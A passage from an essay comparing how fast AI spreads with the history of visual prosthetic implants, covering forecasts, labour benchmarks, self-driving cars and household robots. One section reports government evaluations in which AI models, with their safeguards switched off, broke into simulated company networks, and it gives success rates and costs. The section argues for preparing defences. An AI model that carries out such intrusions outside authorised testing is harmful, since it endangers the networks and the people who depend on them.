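| Getting an upgrade | Often another operation | Usually nothing to install | Shorter |
| What users have to change | Months of training | How they work and how they check results | Little changed |

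AI developers also rely on methods that apply to many tasks. In visual prostheses, putting PRIMA's electrodes on pillars might sharpen its picture but would not help a cortical implant. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four methods that have driven progress in AI: training on large amounts of data, rewarding good results, letting models reason for longer, and building better software around them. All four were still working in October 2026. One new model can therefore improve at many unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9% on a test with simulated robots, where no other model in the comparison scored above 39.4%, and that it had almost twice the next best score on freelance work.

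Forecasting is harder for AI than for implants because nobody can calculate a limit for next year's AI models, whereas an implant's limit can be calculated from its electrode spacing.

Rapid replacement also means that the best evidence is usually about an old model. METR's trial with programmers was careful, but the AI tools it tested were soon obsolete. Evidence about implants often stayed relevant for longer than the product was made. The five-year results for Argus II, for example, were still relevant when Second Sight stopped making it.

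The total delay has three main parts:

delay = time to develop + time to get permission + time for people to adopt

PRIMA took nine years to reach approval. Suppose adoption takes another five, for a total of 14. If developers could cut the first nine years to five months, the total would fall to about 5.4 years, and adoption would take up more than 90% of it. The five years are only an illustration, but they show why people can agree that AI is improving very quickly and still disagree about when it will change most people's work.

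### How quickly AI has closed some gaps

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do work at least as good as a professional's on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while the other models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

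That is a sixteenfold rise, or about one doubling every three months. Visual prostheses have never improved that fast. Without magnification, PRIMA's acuity is about three times as fine as the best result with Argus II, and the two devices' first human trials were ten years apart. The index also measures finished work, which makes it better evidence of usefulness than most tests. But Fable 5.2 fell short on nearly six projects in ten, and the index does not record whether clients have started giving such projects to AI.

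Most forecasters did not expect AI to progress this fast. Todd scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
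| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
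| Effect on employment and the size of the economy | Most forecasters: nothing large by now | Nothing large |

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

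The forecasts were least accurate on tests and mathematics, closer on use, and about right on the wider economy. Revenue is an exception, because customers were paying for AI sooner than expected. By contrast, sales of the Argus II implant were far too low to cover its costs.

Todd also found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have predicted well. Retina Implant's revenue forecast was wrong by far more than that, so this rule should not be applied to implants.

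Some published forecasts did overestimate the speed of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, described unusually rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, reported in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75% (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Todd puts it at 70 to 90%. These figures all come from one short period in which progress had sped up, so they are better evidence against a long delay than for the same pace continuing.

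### The case that use will lag

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will change the world slowly. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be small. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, whether people expect it to save the world or ruin it.

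*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool built on it (innovation) and law firms adopting that tool (diffusion). On this view, most recent progress has been invention, and faster invention does not make law firms change any sooner. Narayanan's presentation on the paper adds that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. Interviews with blind users of Argus II support the same point, since few of them used it for the tasks on which it had tested well.

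Their later work concentrates on reliability. In February 2026 they and other researchers proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Two agents that each get nine tasks in ten right have the same accuracy score, but one may always fail on the same kind of task, which people can learn not to give it, while the other may fail at random, so people have to check everything it does.

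*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that interest in the original essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. It calls this strange, because one product release should not change anyone's view of AI's long-term path. The point also applies to impressive releases. But dozens of results over 18 months are much stronger evidence than one release, and they show invention moving faster than almost anyone expected.

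Their theory is harder to test on diffusion. The lack of effects on employment supports it, as does the finding that AI increased programmers' activity far more than their software releases. But more than half of US employees already use AI at work at least occasionally, which counts against it. AI could also speed up its own diffusion by doing some of the integration work, such as connecting a business's old software to new. The guide concedes that opposing worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. A large change in employment or output within the next few years would be good evidence against their view.

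Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for 50 years, expects longer delays still. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that technologies need over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. For example, the free operating system Linux began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had believed the same about every technology in his examples.

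That warning is fair, but it does not answer the question. Chatbots have spread much faster than Linux did, partly because they need no installation and anyone can type a question. Brooks's argument is stronger for businesses that have to reorganise around a new tool, and strongest for machines that move.

### Self-driving cars and robots

In 1987 Brooks attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. Most people did not think the idea was practical until 2007, when the US defence research agency DARPA held an urban race for driverless cars. Brooks took his first ride in a forerunner of Google's Waymo cars in 2012. By the end of 2024, paying passengers could travel around San Francisco in a Waymo with nobody at the wheel. That was about 37 years after the talk and 17 after the race, although smaller services had started earlier.

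In January 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service like Waymo's, with pick-up and drop-off wherever passengers wanted, before 2032. From a passenger's point of view, he was eight years too pessimistic. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, does not fully concede the point, because remote staff still help cars that get into difficulty, and Waymo does not publish how often. The service is usable for passengers, who care about the journey, but Brooks's objection matters more to investors because the wages of remote staff reduce the savings from having no driver.

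The industry's forecasts were much worse. Brooks collected 20 predictions, mostly made by executives around 2017. None of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true by then.

Waymo is still small. One estimate put its fleet at 1,836 cars across five cities in August 2025, with 800 of them in San Francisco, and Brooks now says it is licensed to run about 4,000 there. Its annual revenue was about $350 million at the end of 2025, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by the following July. It planned to be in ten US cities by the end of 2026. But in May it stopped using freeways after several safety incidents, according to Brooks in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

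A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how human help can hide a technology's limits. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They encountered more than 7,000 dark lights in one day, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A handful of cars would not have exposed this problem. Volunteers in the implant trials also had more help than later buyers did, so an evaluator of either technology should ask how many helpers it would need at full scale.

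After the power cut, Waymo began using software updates to change how every car in its fleet handles an outage. No implant maker has had this advantage. Second Sight, for example, could not have corrected badly placed electrodes in all its patients with a software update.

Household robots are further behind. Some executives promise a robot in 10% of American homes by 2030. Brooks, who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, says nobody has yet shown a robot that can get around an ordinary cluttered house with stairs, even in a laboratory. He also knows of no robot that can reliably help an older person out of bed. Fable 5.2's score with simulated robots suggests that the software is improving quickly, but tests in simulation don't measure the risk of a real robot falling on someone.

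Physical technology sometimes spreads quickly. Brooks admits that he did not foresee how fast launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would increase. The total rose from 46 after eight years to 582 after 16, or about 38% a year. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of those launches, so it did not have to wait for others to change their habits, whereas makers of robots for private homes will.

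### When a capability only has to work once

People rely on an aid only if it works nearly every time. An attacker can fail repeatedly and still do serious damage with one success. If the attempts are independent,

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − success rate)ⁿ

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in three of ten attempts. An implant that worked 30% of the time would be too unreliable to use when crossing a road, but an attacker making ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

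AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier test, it had no weakness planted for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, but an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

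*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra had needed $429 and 42.6 hours. Even a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage 12 out of 12 about one time in 20. The difference between 78% and 99% hardly matters to an attacker, but it could decide whether anyone depends on an aid such as a visual prosthesis.

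The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The result therefore does not show what an ordinary user could do with the public version against a company whose security staff are watching. Repeated attempts are also less useful against real defenders, who may notice the first failure and block the next attempt.

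Other evidence is mixed. The security company Irregular, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The British government has also tried using AI to find flaws to fix in its own public code. Its account of that work, DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), warns that a model with a high test score will not necessarily find real weaknesses.

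These are good reasons to doubt that attacks on well-defended companies will always succeed, but they do little to justify waiting to prepare. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). At the newer rate, task length grows nearly sixfold in a year, rather than less than threefold. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

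Doctors already judge harm from implants by a different standard from benefit. One fatal seizure among 40 people with cortical implants is a serious warning, even though most of the 40 had no seizures. The same reasoning applies to dangerous AI. A visual aid's success under favourable conditions is weak evidence that it will help people at home, but an AI system's success at a cyberattack under such conditions is enough to justify strengthening a network's defences. By the time there was evidence that AI was regularly used for such attacks, people would already have suffered them.

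### Which AI claims are most like implants

| Claim about AI | Resemblance to an implant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A robot can care for older people at home | Very close | It can injure someone, and every home needs its own machine and support |
| AI has designed a new drug | Close | Trials in people take years, however quickly AI finds the molecule |
| Cars can drive themselves | Fairly close | Safety and local permission slow expansion, but a company can update its whole fleet |
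| AI can do office or freelance work | Partial | Models improve within months, but clients still have to check the work and change how they operate |
| AI can break into computer networks | Slight | Copies are cheap, and one success can be enough |
| AI has proved a theorem | Very slight | A computer can check the proof, and it only has to be right once |

The implant makers' long delays have no bearing on a theorem, because a proof is complete once it has been demonstrated and stays true even if nobody uses it every day. For a care robot, a forecaster could reasonably start from the 20 to 33% that the record suggests for an approved implant, and should go lower if the robot has only appeared in a company's video.

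Some systems use AI to adjust the signals from a cortical implant. Developers can replace the software in a day, but the electrodes stay where the surgeon put them. A better model may improve the results from those electrodes up to a point, after which further improvement requires another operation.

Office work is the hardest field to fit into this comparison. The Remote Labor Index suggests that waiting for AI to become good enough may take months, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests that waiting for organisations to use it well may take many years. Clients' behaviour would help show which delay matters more. If clients start giving AI the kinds of projects it now completes well, and keep doing so without having a professional redo the work, the delay in this field is much shorter than the history of implants suggests. If scores keep rising and clients still hire people for the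 same projects, the comparison with implants will look stronger than it does now.
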